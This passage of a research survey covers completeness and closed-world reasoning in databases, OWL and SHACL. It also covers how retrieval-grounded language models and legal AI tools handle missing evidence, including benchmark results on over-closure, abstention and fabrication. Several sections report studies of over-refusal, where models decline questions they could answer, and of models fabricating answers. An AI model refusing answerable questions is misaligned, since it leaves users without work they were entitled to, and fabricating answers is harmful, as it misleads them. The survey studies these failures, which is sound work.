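Database researchers developed the same idea for sources that many people query. Amihai Motro's *Integrity = Validity + Completeness* (1989) argued that a sound database must contain everything true and nothing false, and proposed telling users how far each answer met both standards.

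Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, give a definition that compares the actual knowledge base, K, with an ideal one, Kⁱ, that contains every true statement on the subject. If σ selects some part of the subject, such as everyone Marie Curie advised, then K is complete for σ when

σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ)

If the list of Curie's advisees is complete and Louis de Broglie isn't on it, she did not advise him. A reliable count can also show how incomplete a list is. In the survey's example, Curie received 37 awards and the knowledge base lists two. Its recall is therefore 2/37, or about 5%, so an award's absence from the list is very weak evidence that she didn't receive it.

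A completeness statement about one table doesn't guarantee a complete answer to a query that combines several. Alon Levy's *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases* (1996) reduces this to whether an update could change the answer, where the update adds a record that the declarations allow to be missing.

Suppose that a database has every winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics but only some of their citizenships. A list of all the winners is complete, because it doesn't depend on citizenship. A list of Polish winners may silently omit someone whose Polish citizenship isn't recorded. A list of winners who are *not* US citizens may falsely include someone whose US citizenship isn't recorded.

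Some public websites publish such statements. Razniewski and colleagues found them for Argentina's Nobel laureates on Wikipedia, a film's cast on IMDb, and the mapping of city districts on OpenStreetMap. Writing them by hand for all of Wikidata, which has more than 100 million items, would be an enormous job, so researchers have also tried to predict completeness.

The simplest way to predict completeness is to assume that if a knowledge base has at least one value for some property of a person, there are no more. This is close to SCHOLAR's assumption about single values. It works well for birthplaces but would wrongly treat Curie's two listed awards as her only ones. Other clues include whether the person is famous and whether the number of values has stopped changing. One system that combined such clues scored between 90% and 100% on F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses, for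 nine of ten properties. The exception was spouses, because it remained hard to tell whether someone had been married more often than the record showed.

Some properties are too loosely defined for any list of their values to be complete. Albert Einstein played the violin as a hobby, but whether walking or eating chocolate also counted depends on how "hobby" is defined. A maintainer would have to narrow the category, for example to hobbies that people pursue through a registered club, before declaring a list of hobbies complete.

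*Discoverable Agent Knowledge* (2026) applies these ideas to knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. In its example, a conference organiser asks an AI assistant for researchers who have published recently but have never been invited speakers at a major conference. If the graph has no completeness statements, the assistant can find recorded speakers but can't establish that anyone else has never spoken. If the graph's maintainers declare its record of invited speakers complete, the assistant can conclude that anyone missing from the record has never been one. According to the paper, Wikidata and DBpedia are unsuitable for such questions unless someone adds these declarations.

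Even that declaration covers only half of the request. If the graph lacks some recent papers, the shortlist will leave out eligible researchers, even if everyone on it qualifies.

### OWL and SHACL

Two World Wide Web Consortium standards, OWL and SHACL, treat missing information differently. OWL, a language for definitions and rules from which a program can draw conclusions, makes the open-world assumption. SHACL, a language for checking whether data meet stated requirements, checks only what is in the data.

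Suppose a hospital has a rule that every patient has a date of birth, and Ana's record doesn't contain one. An OWL reasoner concludes that she has a date of birth and reports no error. A SHACL validator reports that her record breaks the rule. The two results are compatible because the first is about Ana and the second is about her record.

SHACL can therefore reveal missing data if somebody writes the right requirement. Ana, whom nobody has asked about allergies, would pass a rule that patients receiving penicillin must have no recorded penicillin allergy. If the rule instead required a dated allergy check, she would fail, prompting someone to ask her. Neither rule would help with a patient who had no record at all.

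OWL also lets an author state that a set is closed. If the author defines the members of the European Union as exactly the countries on a list, and states that Switzerland is different from each of them, a reasoner can conclude that Switzerland isn't a member. The second statement is necessary because OWL allows two names to refer to the same thing.

### When the declaration is wrong

A person or program has to decide that a source is complete, and a declaration of completeness can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose that declarations about drug tables are right 95% of the time, and that a table wrongly declared complete still lists 80% of interactions. Tables declared complete then list 99% of interactions on average. If an unlisted pair of drugs had an even chance of interacting before the table was checked, the risk falls from 17% without the declaration to 1% with it.

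The remaining errors are mostly in the tables with false declarations. In those tables the risk for such a pair is still 17%, and the program now returns "no" instead of "unknown". Any rule that relies on a wrong "no" can also give a wrong result, as the penicillin rule can when a nurse wrongly ticks "asked".

Declarations also go out of date. Anyone who had declared a list of pneumonia-causing bacteria complete would have had to withdraw the claim when researchers identified *Legionella*. Statements that a source is *incomplete* can expire too. Razniewski and colleagues decline to name a real entry with missing facts, because whenever they did so in earlier papers, readers filled in the gaps. A system that still relied on the old statement would answer "unknown" when the updated records supported a "no".

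Dating the declaration helps with both problems, as the Softbot's expiry times did, but how long a declaration should be trusted depends on the subject. A list of a country's past presidents stays complete until the next one takes office, while a directory listing on a busy computer may stay complete for only seconds.

It also matters who makes the declaration. An airline can vouch that its own list of flights is complete, but nobody can vouch for a complete list of drug interactions, since some are still undiscovered. The maintainer of a drug table could truthfully make a narrower claim, such as that the table includes every interaction on the manufacturers' labels as of 1 June. The program could then report that no label in force on that date lists an interaction between the two drugs, and the doctor would still have to judge how much the labels leave out.

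## What retrieval changes when the evidence is missing

A hospital pharmacy might keep a page on every drug it stocks and correctly declare the set complete. A retrieval-grounded model that answers questions about those drugs still receives only the few passages that a search system selects for each question. A true and relevant fact can be lost at several points in this process.

### Six steps from documents to answer

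Suppose a doctor asks which of the pharmacy's drugs need a lower dose in patients with kidney disease.

1. The corpus is the collection of documents that the system can search. If nobody has loaded the page on one drug, no later step can find it there.
2. Software splits each document into short passages. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, used passages of 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) with an overlap of 50. A drug's usual dose may land in one passage and the exception for kidney patients in another.
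3. A search system scores the passages by their similarity to the question. A page that answers it in different terms may score below pages that mention kidneys for some other reason.
4. The system keeps only the highest-scoring passages, often five or ten of them, known as the top *k*.
5. An instruction tells the model to answer only from these passages. This is meant to keep out false things the model picked up in training, but it also keeps out true ones.
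6. The model writes an answer, and may overlook a fact in the passages or fail to connect two of them.

Splitting a document into passages can separate even the rows of a single table. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) mentions a question about how many food allergens US labels must declare. The answer has been nine since sesame was added in 2023, and the evidence is a table in a Wikipedia article. If a split put the last row in a different passage, the model would receive a table that listed eight allergens and looked complete.

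Small losses at each step add up. Suppose the corpus contains the answer to 95% of questions, the search finds it for 85% of those, and the model uses it 95% of the time when it is found. The model then answers about 77% of questions from evidence (0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95).

| What happens | Questions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The corpus lacks the answer | 50 |
| The search misses it | 143 |
| The model overlooks it | 40 |
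| The model answers from the evidence | 767 |

For the 193 questions in the first two rows, the model receives passages that don't contain the answer and don't show whether the corpus lacked it or the search missed it. Even if the corpus is declared complete, finding nothing relevant in these passages therefore doesn't justify answering "no" unless the search was also exhaustive.

Questions whose answer is a list lose more. If 20 drugs need a lower dose and each has its own page, a system that keeps ten passages can support at most ten names, so its recall can't exceed 50%. If two of the ten passages are irrelevant, the limit falls to 40%. Elchafei and colleagues kept five passages, which would limit recall to 25% if all five were relevant. The answer may still look complete, because the model usually has no count of the matching passages that were left out. Keeping more passages (a larger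 *k*) raises the limit but also brings in more irrelevant text.

Expert systems mostly avoided this loss. Their knowledge bases had gaps, but programs such as MYCIN could search everything the knowledge base did contain.

### A second source of answers

A language model can also draw on its training, so each of the 193 questions without evidence has five possible outcomes. The model may abstain, answer "no", leave an item out of a longer answer, make something up, or give the right answer from memory.

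The instruction to use only the passages is supposed to rule out the last two, but it is just more text in the prompt, so a model can still produce a fact that appears in none of its passages. Reiter could prove what a closed database would answer, but researchers have to test a language model to find out what it will answer.

### Sufficient and insufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts questions by whether the retrieved text is enough to answer them. It calls a context sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in it.

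Sufficient context has to do more than be on topic. If a question asks what country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. But the definition doesn't require the plausible answer to be true, so an outdated page can be sufficient context for a wrong answer.

Joren and colleagues tested whether a model could reproduce the labels people had given to 115 difficult examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. Searching the text for the known right answer agreed with them 81% of the time. Gemini didn't need to be given the right answer, so a live system could run the same check before replying.

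The rater found that standard test sets often lack the evidence their questions need. In FreshQA, where people had picked out the supporting web pages, 77% of questions had sufficient context. In Musique, whose questions require joining several facts, only 45% did.

The next table shows how five models did on the hand-labelled examples, 63 of which had sufficient context and 52 of which did not.

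| Model | Sufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 2% | 14% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 5% | 13% | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 11% | 3% | 10% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78% | 5% | 18% | 8% | 73% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% | 3% | 25% | 10% | 56% | 35% |

When the evidence was missing, every model abstained at least half the time, but each also answered between 15% and 40% of the questions wrongly. Claude gave the fewest wrong answers when the evidence was present (3%) but the second most when it was missing. With only 52 examples, one answer changes a figure by about two points, so the ranking of the models is much less certain than the overall pattern.

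On the larger test sets, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude correctly answered between 33% and 61% of the questions that the rater labeled as having insufficient context, although the prompt told them to answer only from the search results. Some of these were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and some reflected mistakes by the rater. In other cases, the passages contained one of the facts needed and the model supplied the rest from its training, so the instruction had not restricted the models to the search results.

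Retrieval also made the models abstain less often. Claude abstained on 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 19%, and GPT-4o's only from 34% to 31%. Some of this drop is appropriate, since documents often supply the answer. But Joren and colleagues suspect that any text at all makes a model more confident.

Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma's wrong answers rose from 10% with no context to 66% with insufficient context. But the 10% is for the whole question set, while the 66% is only for questions whose retrieved text was insufficient. Those questions may be harder, so the retrieved documents may not account for all of the increase.

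### When to decline

Abstaining whenever the sufficiency check fails would throw away all the right answers that models give on insufficient context. Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues (2025) object in the slides for *Sufficient Context* that this would "leave a lot of correctness on the table".

Their alternative, selective answering, combines the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right. A small statistical model turns the two into a score, and the system abstains if the score falls below a threshold. An operator can set the threshold high for medical questions and lower where a wrong answer does little harm. MYCIN's 0.2 cutoff worked similarly, except that MYCIN dropped an organism without telling the doctor, while this system openly declines to answer.

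Adding the sufficiency label to the confidence estimate raised Gemma's accuracy on answered questions by more than ten percentage points on HotpotQA, another multi-fact test set, when the threshold was strict. It raised Gemini's accuracy by more than five points when the system answered about 70% of the questions. It made no difference for Gemma on Musique, probably because the model got so few of those questions right.

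Training models to say "I don't know" worked worse. Joren and colleagues retrained Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 Musique examples, after replacing the answer with "I don't know" in a fifth of them. The share of questions on which the model abstained fell from 12% to about 2%, and the share it got wrong rose from 59% to about 75%. This happened whether they chose the changed examples at random or because their context was insufficient.

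All the models in these experiments came out between May and August 2024. Current models are far more capable, so the error rates are out of date. The method still applies, because any system can receive passages that lack the answer.

### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools have advertised retrieval as a cure for fabrication. LexisNexis promised answers grounded in "the closed universe of authoritative content", which nearly describes an expert system. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that promise on three commercial products and compared them with GPT-4 without retrieval.

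They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't later pick the ones that made the tools look bad. The set included bar exam questions, issues on which courts disagree, recent changes in the law and questions with a false premise. Between March and May 2024 they asked each system the questions and graded the answers by hand. A fourth person independently graded a sample of 48 and agreed with the original grades 85% of the time.

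The GPT-4 figures below come from *Hallucination-Free?* by way of *Trust But Verify*, a guide for lawyers.

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no retrieval | 49% | 8% | 43% |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 but gave more incomplete answers, which at first looks like the same trade-off that expert systems make. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by its publisher's lawyers and not cases and statutes, gave incomplete answers far more often than any of the others.

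It was also only slightly more reliable than GPT-4 when it did answer. Excluding incomplete answers, 46% of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 47% for GPT-4 and 44% for Westlaw. It and Westlaw produced fewer false answers than GPT-4 mainly because they answered less often. Lexis+ AI hallucinated only 21% of its complete answers, and it also gave accurate answers more often than GPT-4.

The comparison with GPT-4 does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because GPT-4 was prompted not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which must have made it less likely to decline to answer. The commercial tools had their own hidden instructions. Westlaw's tool offers the closest comparison, since it appeared to run on GPT-4, but its version and prompts were unknown.

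The grades also don't correspond neatly to fabrication and omission. Magesh and colleagues called an answer incomplete if the system refused, gave an irrelevant reply, or said something correct without citing a source. A lawyer can see when the system has refused or left out a citation, so most of the problems counted in this column are visible to the user.

The study counted an accurate answer as correct even if it didn't fully address the question, so the 65% for Lexis+ AI may include answers that silently omitted an important exception or a second line of cases.

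Some of the answers counted as hallucinations contained false negatives or omissions rather than invented sources. Westlaw's tool wrongly said that the Supreme Court's decision in *Reid v. Fargo* did not mention an earlier case, *The Hesper*, when the court had expressly relied on it. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a case, but didn't mention that the court in that case had struck the law down.

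Magesh and colleagues could often trace an error to a step in the pipeline because the tools displayed the documents they had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI. When someone asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, the tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Poor retrieval contributed to only 20% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, while mistakes in reasoning from the documents contributed to 61%. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw.

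These results are more than two years old, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test. Independent evaluations have not kept up with the products. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reviews the few published evaluations of legal AI and finds that they measure different tasks, each at a single point in time, so comparing them cannot reveal a trend.

For general-purpose models, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a later comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of made-up citations did not steadily fall. GPT-5.1 made up citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The paper also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

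The court cases provide little evidence about retrieval tools. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) says that most incidents reported by then involved consumer chatbots, not legal research platforms. Judges and opposing lawyers can also spot a made-up case much more easily than a real one that a tool left out.

Missing items matter even more in the surveys of the law in all fifty states that Westlaw and Lexis+ AI now offer. Westlaw promises "comprehensive reports". A survey that covered 44 states correctly and left out six could mislead a company that operates in all fifty, even if every sentence in it were true. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluations should examine the authority a system omitted as well as the authority it offered.

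### Ten irrelevant documents

The legal study compared different products. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (AAAI 2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the documents. They used simple factual questions that a single document could answer. They chose irrelevant documents that resembled the question in wording or meaning, as a real search engine's mistakes would.

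In their example, a model can say when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended, but after receiving a passage about a new bobsleigh event at those games, it replies that it doesn't know. They call this over-refusal, where a model declines to answer a question it could have answered without the passage.

The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, calculated from the precision and refusal rates in the paper. The last three rows are for copies of the model that Zhou and colleagues trained further in different ways.

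| Model and documents | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no documents | 40% | 57% | 3% |
| Original, one useful and nine irrelevant | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Original, ten irrelevant | 11% | 53% | 36% |
| Trained to refuse questions it got wrong, ten irrelevant | 8% | 20% | 72% |
| Trained with irrelevant documents, ten irrelevant | 33% | 24% | 42% |
| Trained with useful documents, ten irrelevant | 40% | 60% | 0% |

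With one useful document among ten, wrong answers fell from 57% to 14% and the model stopped refusing. When all ten were irrelevant, refusals rose by 33 percentage points, but wrong answers fell by only four. Nearly all of the increase in refusals was matched by a drop in right answers, from 40% to 11%.

Further training the model to refuse questions it had got wrong reduced wrong answers to 20%, but it then refused 68% of the questions it should have been able to answer. The copy trained with irrelevant documents did better, because it was trained to give the right answer if the model could do so unaided and to refuse otherwise. But when one of the ten documents was useful, that copy refused 23% of questions, whereas the original model refused none.

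Zhou and colleagues also tried a two-stage remedy that first checks the model's confidence without any documents. If the model is confident enough, the system uses that answer and ignores the search results. Otherwise, it compares the model's confidence with and without the documents, and refuses only if neither source seems adequate. With the original model and ten irrelevant documents, a simple confidence threshold made the system refuse 77% of the questions it should have answered. The two-stage method reduced this to 28% and gave better results overall, but the system again gives fabricated answers when the model is confident and wrong.

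### One model under three instructions

Retrieval usually gives a model new evidence and restricts the model to that evidence. The comparison with expert systems concerns only the restriction. To isolate its effect, an experimenter has to keep the documents the same and change only the instruction.

Elchafei and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B on 3,000 HotpotQA questions and 1,500 medical ones. They broke the questions into smaller ones, which they call facets, and retrieved five passages for each facet. Every model answered each facet in three modes. In strict mode, it had to answer from the passages alone or return "NO_ANSWER". In soft mode, it could combine the passages with what it had learned in training. In the third mode, it received no passages.

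One question was about the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier whose title indicated that he had been castrated. The correct answer was Serb. GPT-4o mini gave it without passages, wrongly answered "Bosnian" in soft mode, and returned "NO_ANSWER" in strict mode. Retrieval therefore introduced the error, and the strict instruction replaced it with an abstention. Gemini answered "Bosnian" in all three modes, so the strict instruction didn't prevent its error.

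When Elchafei and colleagues combined the facet answers into full answers, soft mode scored higher than strict mode in all 21 of their comparisons by model and question type or difficulty. Strict mode scored lower than using no documents in 16 of the 21. Three of the five exceptions were on questions that require connecting information from different documents, where all three models did better with the passages. On complex medical questions, Gemini scored 0.18 in strict mode, 0.36 in soft mode and 0.34 without documents, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answer.

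The scale measures word overlap, which makes these gaps hard to interpret. On a question about which Oklahoma footballer won the Heisman Trophy, "Billy Vessels" scored 1.00, while a two-sentence answer naming the same man scored 0.16. Some of the difference between modes may therefore come from answer length. A wrong answer and "NO_ANSWER" can also both score zero, so a low score in strict mode doesn't show which one the model gave.

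Elchafei and colleagues also compared the modes to sort the facets. They report that models overrode relevant evidence in 42% of HotpotQA facets and 28% of medical ones, and that the search found nothing relevant in only 6% and 7%. They conclude that getting models to use evidence is a bigger problem than finding it.

That conclusion is less certain than the percentages make it seem. A facet counts as overridden if the search found a relevant passage and strict mode failed, but soft mode or the model's memory succeeded. In the Heisman example, the passages for the second facet were highly similar to the question but, according to the paper, didn't fully support the answer. Joren and colleagues would call that insufficient context. A model that returns "NO_ANSWER" there has followed its instructions, because the evidence was missing. Some of the 42% must be cases like this, though the published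 categories don't show how many.

However these facets should be labeled, they are a sign of what is lost when a model is restricted to the passages. In each, the model gave an answer when it could use its training, or had only its training to use, but failed to give that answer under the restriction.

### Whether fabrication falls as omission rises

To show the expert-system exchange of fabrications for omissions in a language model, an experiment has to find fewer of the first and more of the second in the same system on the same questions. Joren and colleagues ran two small models with and without retrieval before retraining them, which allows a direct comparison. Each arrow runs from the result without documents to the result with retrieved documents.

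| Model and test set | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Musique | 3% → 20% | 21% → 27% | 76% → 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 19% → 37% | 24% → 23% | 57% → 40% |
| Mistral 7B, Musique | 7% → 29% | 64% → 59% | 30% → 12% |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 32% → 47% | 60% → 44% | 8% → 9% |

Only the last row fits the pattern, and its rise in abstentions is too small to mean much. In two other rows, wrong answers and abstentions both fell. Llama on Musique abstained less and gave more wrong answers once it had documents, which is the reverse of what an expert system does.

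The results for Qwen show why the direction can vary. Suppose a search supplies a useful document for 81% of questions, as in the pipeline example, and only irrelevant ones for the rest. Averaging the original model's results in those proportions gives 72% right, 21% wrong and 7% refused, compared with 40%, 57% and 3% without documents. Retrieval does exchange some fabrication for abstention here, but wrong answers fall by 36 points while refusals rise by only four. If the search succeeded for 93% of questions or more, refusals wouldn't rise at all.

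Deliberately making a model more cautious produces the clearest tradeoff. With a higher threshold in selective answering, the system answers fewer questions but gets a larger share of them right. Training Qwen to refuse had a similar effect. The downside in both cases is that the model openly says "I don't know" more often, which is the mildest form of omission.

None of these experiments measured whether silent omissions increase. Joren, Zhou, Elchafei and their colleagues mostly asked for a single short answer, such as a name or a date, so a correct reply could hardly be incomplete. Magesh and colleagues did ask for long answers, but they graded correct partial answers as correct, so a model that named only ten of the pharmacy's 20 drugs would have been marked correct.

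## Whether language models can tell partial from complete evidence

When a search found nothing, an expert system did what its builders had programmed it to do. A language model usually has to judge from the wording of its prompt whether the evidence is complete. Two benchmarks from 2026 test that judgement by changing how complete the evidence is while keeping the question and facts the same.

### One list with two descriptions

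Min and colleagues generated 2,500 pairs of test items about invented records, such as grant rules and lists of conference papers. Both items in a pair have the same question and the same facts, which never include the thing asked about. The right answer is "no" for one item, because the evidence covers the whole question, and "unknown" for the other, because the evidence is partial or is complete only for something else.

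If S(q) is the scope of the question and S(E) is the scope of the evidence, "no" is correct only when the evidence is complete for S(E) and

S(q) ⊆ S(E)

where ⊆ means "lies within". A complete index of main-track papers fails this test if the question is about every track.

Over-closure means answering "no" when the evidence is too incomplete to support it, measured as the share of "unknown" items that a model answers "no". Under-closure means answering "unknown" when complete evidence supports "no", measured as the share of "no" items that a model answers "unknown". A model that always answered "no" would have an under-closure rate of zero, so Min and colleagues also counted how often a model answered both items in a pair correctly.

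The table gives the results for a plain prompt, which asked whether the absence justified a negative answer but didn't explain when it would.

| Model | Over-closure | Under-closure | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 22% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 12% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76% | 1% | 23% |

All three models answered "no" too readily. The problem would probably be worse in a retrieval system, because half of the items in this test have complete evidence, while search results are seldom complete. Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions whose evidence contains no match, and the evidence is complete for 200 of them. At Haiku's error rates, it would give 176 justified "no" answers and 326 unjustified ones, so 65% of its "no" answers would be unjustified, though some of those might still be true.

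### Master indexes and highlights digests

The pairs fall into four groups by how they present completeness. The first states it outright, and the second paraphrases it, for example as "the official registry of all" the items. The third only names the type of source. The fourth prominently mentions a complete source but does not establish that the facts shown are everything in that source.

The question in one pair from the third group is whether an invented conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both halves of the pair show the same titles, which come from "the master index" of the proceedings in one half and from "the highlights digest" in the other.

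The next table shows how often models got both halves right when some of the evidence was partial. These figures come from a more helpful prompt, which included the rule for answering and an instruction to reason step by step.

| How the text conveys completeness | Qwen | Haiku | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| Paraphrased | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Type of source only | 9% | 15% | 6% |
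| Misleading mention of a complete source | 33% | 76% | 62% |

The models applied the rule almost perfectly when the text made clear that a list was partial, but they rarely inferred this from a phrase like "highlights digest". In the group of items that relied on such phrases, nearly all the errors were on the partial halves. Haiku, for example, got 93% of the complete halves right and 22% of the partial ones. With the plain prompt, Gemma answered "no" to every partial item in the group.

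Some of these labels are debatable. An "activity feed" counted as a partial source, for example, though it might well log everything. The program that generated the items also supplied the correct answers, and people checked only a sample. But a highlights digest is very unlikely to be a full list, and no model got more than 32% of the digest items right with any of the four main prompts.

Min and colleagues also had the models write down what the question covered, what the evidence covered, and whether the evidence was complete for the question. When the final verdict was wrong, the first mistake was most often in what they wrote about the evidence's coverage (50% of errors for Qwen, 45% for Haiku and 72% for Gemma).

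### What instructions change

Each cell below gives the over-closure rate followed by the under-closure rate, across all the pairs.

| Prompt | Qwen | Haiku | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| Rule stated | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule, with "unknown" as the default if unsure | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
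| Rule, with a second look at the answer | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |

Asking Qwen to take a second look cut its over-closure from 27% to 9% but raised its under-closure from 13% to 42%. The same instruction made Gemma answer "no" more often. Min and colleagues conclude that prompts redistribute errors instead of removing them. This fits the last two rows but understates the benefit of step-by-step reasoning, which raised the share of pairs with both halves right to between 68% and 80%. Step-by-step reasoning barely helped, however, with sources that were only implicitly partial.

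Wording elsewhere in a conversation can matter just as much. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), an earlier confident reply from the assistant lowered a Gemma model's abstention rate by 32 percentage points when the evidence was neutral. For gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the abstention rate rose by 41 points when a user insisted on a claim. The user's message also asked the model to confirm the claim, so the request, rather than the pressure, may have caused some of that rise.

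### Conference proceedings and drug labels

Min and colleagues then used real documents. In one set of questions, they asked whether a phrase appeared in any paper title in two collections of conference proceedings. The model received every title from both collections, every title from only one, or a selection from both. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model and prompt | Both collections in full ("no") | One collection in full ("unknown") | Selected titles ("unknown") |
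|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain | 35% | 94% | 74% |
| Qwen, rule and reasoning | 89% | 100% | 67% |
| Haiku, plain | 63% | 63% | 20% |
| Haiku, rule and reasoning | 100% | 98% | 28% |
| Gemma, plain | 97% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemma, rule and reasoning | 100% | 94% | 3% |

With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, every model still did worst on selected titles. But Qwen, which had tended to answer "no" on the invented records, now tended to answer "unknown". With the rule but no step-by-step reasoning, it answered "unknown" to every proceedings question. A model's over-closure rate on one kind of document is therefore a poor predictor of its rate on another.

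The second set used drug labels. One question was whether the warnings section of the atropine label contained the exact phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model saw the whole section, a single subsection, or the label's Highlights page, which carries a warning that it doesn't contain all the information needed to use the drug. Despite this warning, Haiku answered "no" from the Highlights pages 81% of the time with the plain prompt. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, it correctly answered "unknown" 85% of the time, and the other two models did so at least 97% of the time.

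### When the prompt declares what is complete

ClosureBench states in the prompt how to treat missing facts, so models don't have to guess. Belardinelli and colleagues wrote 320 scenarios and gave each one to the models under an open-world, a closed-world and a local closed-world rule, for a total of 960 items. For the local version, the prompt lists the relations whose records are complete.

In the full version of the deployment example, the only fact is that Service F passed its unit tests. The only rule is that a service may deploy to production if it passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The question is whether Service F may deploy. Nothing in the prompt mentions its approval, so the rule doesn't fire and nobody can derive that F may deploy. The right answer then depends on the declaration:

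- Under the open-world rule, it is "unknown".
- Under the closed-world rule, it is "false".
- Under the local rule, the prompt declares two relations complete, which services have approval and which may deploy. The answer is again "false".

Declaring only the approvals complete would show that F has no approval, but not that F isn't allowed to deploy. The deployment rule contains "if" and not "only if", so F might be allowed to deploy for some other reason. Clark's completed database would add the "only if", but ClosureBench doesn't add it unless the relation in the question is complete.

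In 128 of the scenarios, the facts settle the answer, so the choice of rule makes no difference. The other 192 test whether a model follows the rule. A program that ignored the rule and called every missing fact unknown would correctly answer all 384 items in the first group, plus all 192 open-world items and half of the 192 local items in the second. It would score 70% (672 of 960) without getting any scenario in the second group right under all three rules.

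| Model | All items right | Right under all three rules (192 scenarios) | Local rule, relation complete ("false") | Local rule, relation not complete ("unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71% | 18% | 5% | 52% |
| Mistral Small | 80% | 28% | 32% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90% | 69% | 50% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 77% | 62% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 96% | 78% | 57% | 100% |
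| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99% | 99.7% | 100% |

Scout's 71% is barely better than a model would score by ignoring the rule. Both DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium always left a question open when they should have, but they also left it open in 38% to 50% of cases where the prompt had declared the relation complete. Maverick made almost no mistakes, which suggests that the items are clear and the task is well within a language model's ability.

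### Decisions based on missing entries

Belardinelli and colleagues also asked the models to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When the record already ruled out the request, the DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium asked for more information 21% to 23% of the time. Mistral Small did so 39% of the time and Scout 46%, while Maverick never did.

Another test provided two sources, one complete for certain relations and one partial. Mistral Medium never treated a gap in the partial source as final, but it treated 29% of the gaps in the complete source as open. DeepSeek Flash treated 30% of the gaps in the partial source as final and 5% of those in the complete source as open. DeepSeek Pro's rates were 0% and 14%, so even two models from one company can differ in which error they make more often.

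The last test changed which relations were declared complete during a conversation. At first none were, then all were, and then only those on a shorter list. All six models almost always switched from "unknown" to "false" at the second step. In half the conversations, the relation in question was still on the list at the third step, so the answer should have stayed "false". Scout went back to "unknown" in 97% of those cases, Mistral Small in 79%, Mistral Medium in 33% and DeepSeek Pro in 4%. Some models seem to have reacted to the list getting shorter, regardless of whether it still included the relation.

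### Why the errors run in opposite directions

The two benchmarks have no models in common, which may explain part of the difference, but the prompts are a likelier explanation. Min and colleagues' hardest items show a list with no explicit warning that anything is missing. People often treat a list as complete for the purpose at hand, and a model trained on their writing may do the same. Under ClosureBench's local rule, the model is told that some information is missing and has to notice that the relation in question is an exception. Each kind of prompt makes one answer seem obvious, and models typically err by giving that answer when it is wrong.

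Some of the results fit this explanation. Over-closure on partial sources nearly disappeared when the text called them partial and the models reasoned step by step. Stating the rule made Haiku under-close more often, and the models in ClosureBench readily switched to "false" when the prompt declared everything complete. But the explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek Flash's tendency to treat partial sources as final, or Qwen's caution with real proceedings, because Qwen's prompt contained no such warning.

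Builders often respond to over-closure with a blanket instruction. The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that turns a language model's knowledge into an encyclopedia, includes the rule that "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence", with three worked examples. Without this rule, according to the paper, a model confuses "the evidence does not mention this" with "the evidence refutes this". The rule suits a checker that works from a sample of documents, but it would cause under-closure every time if the source were a complete register.

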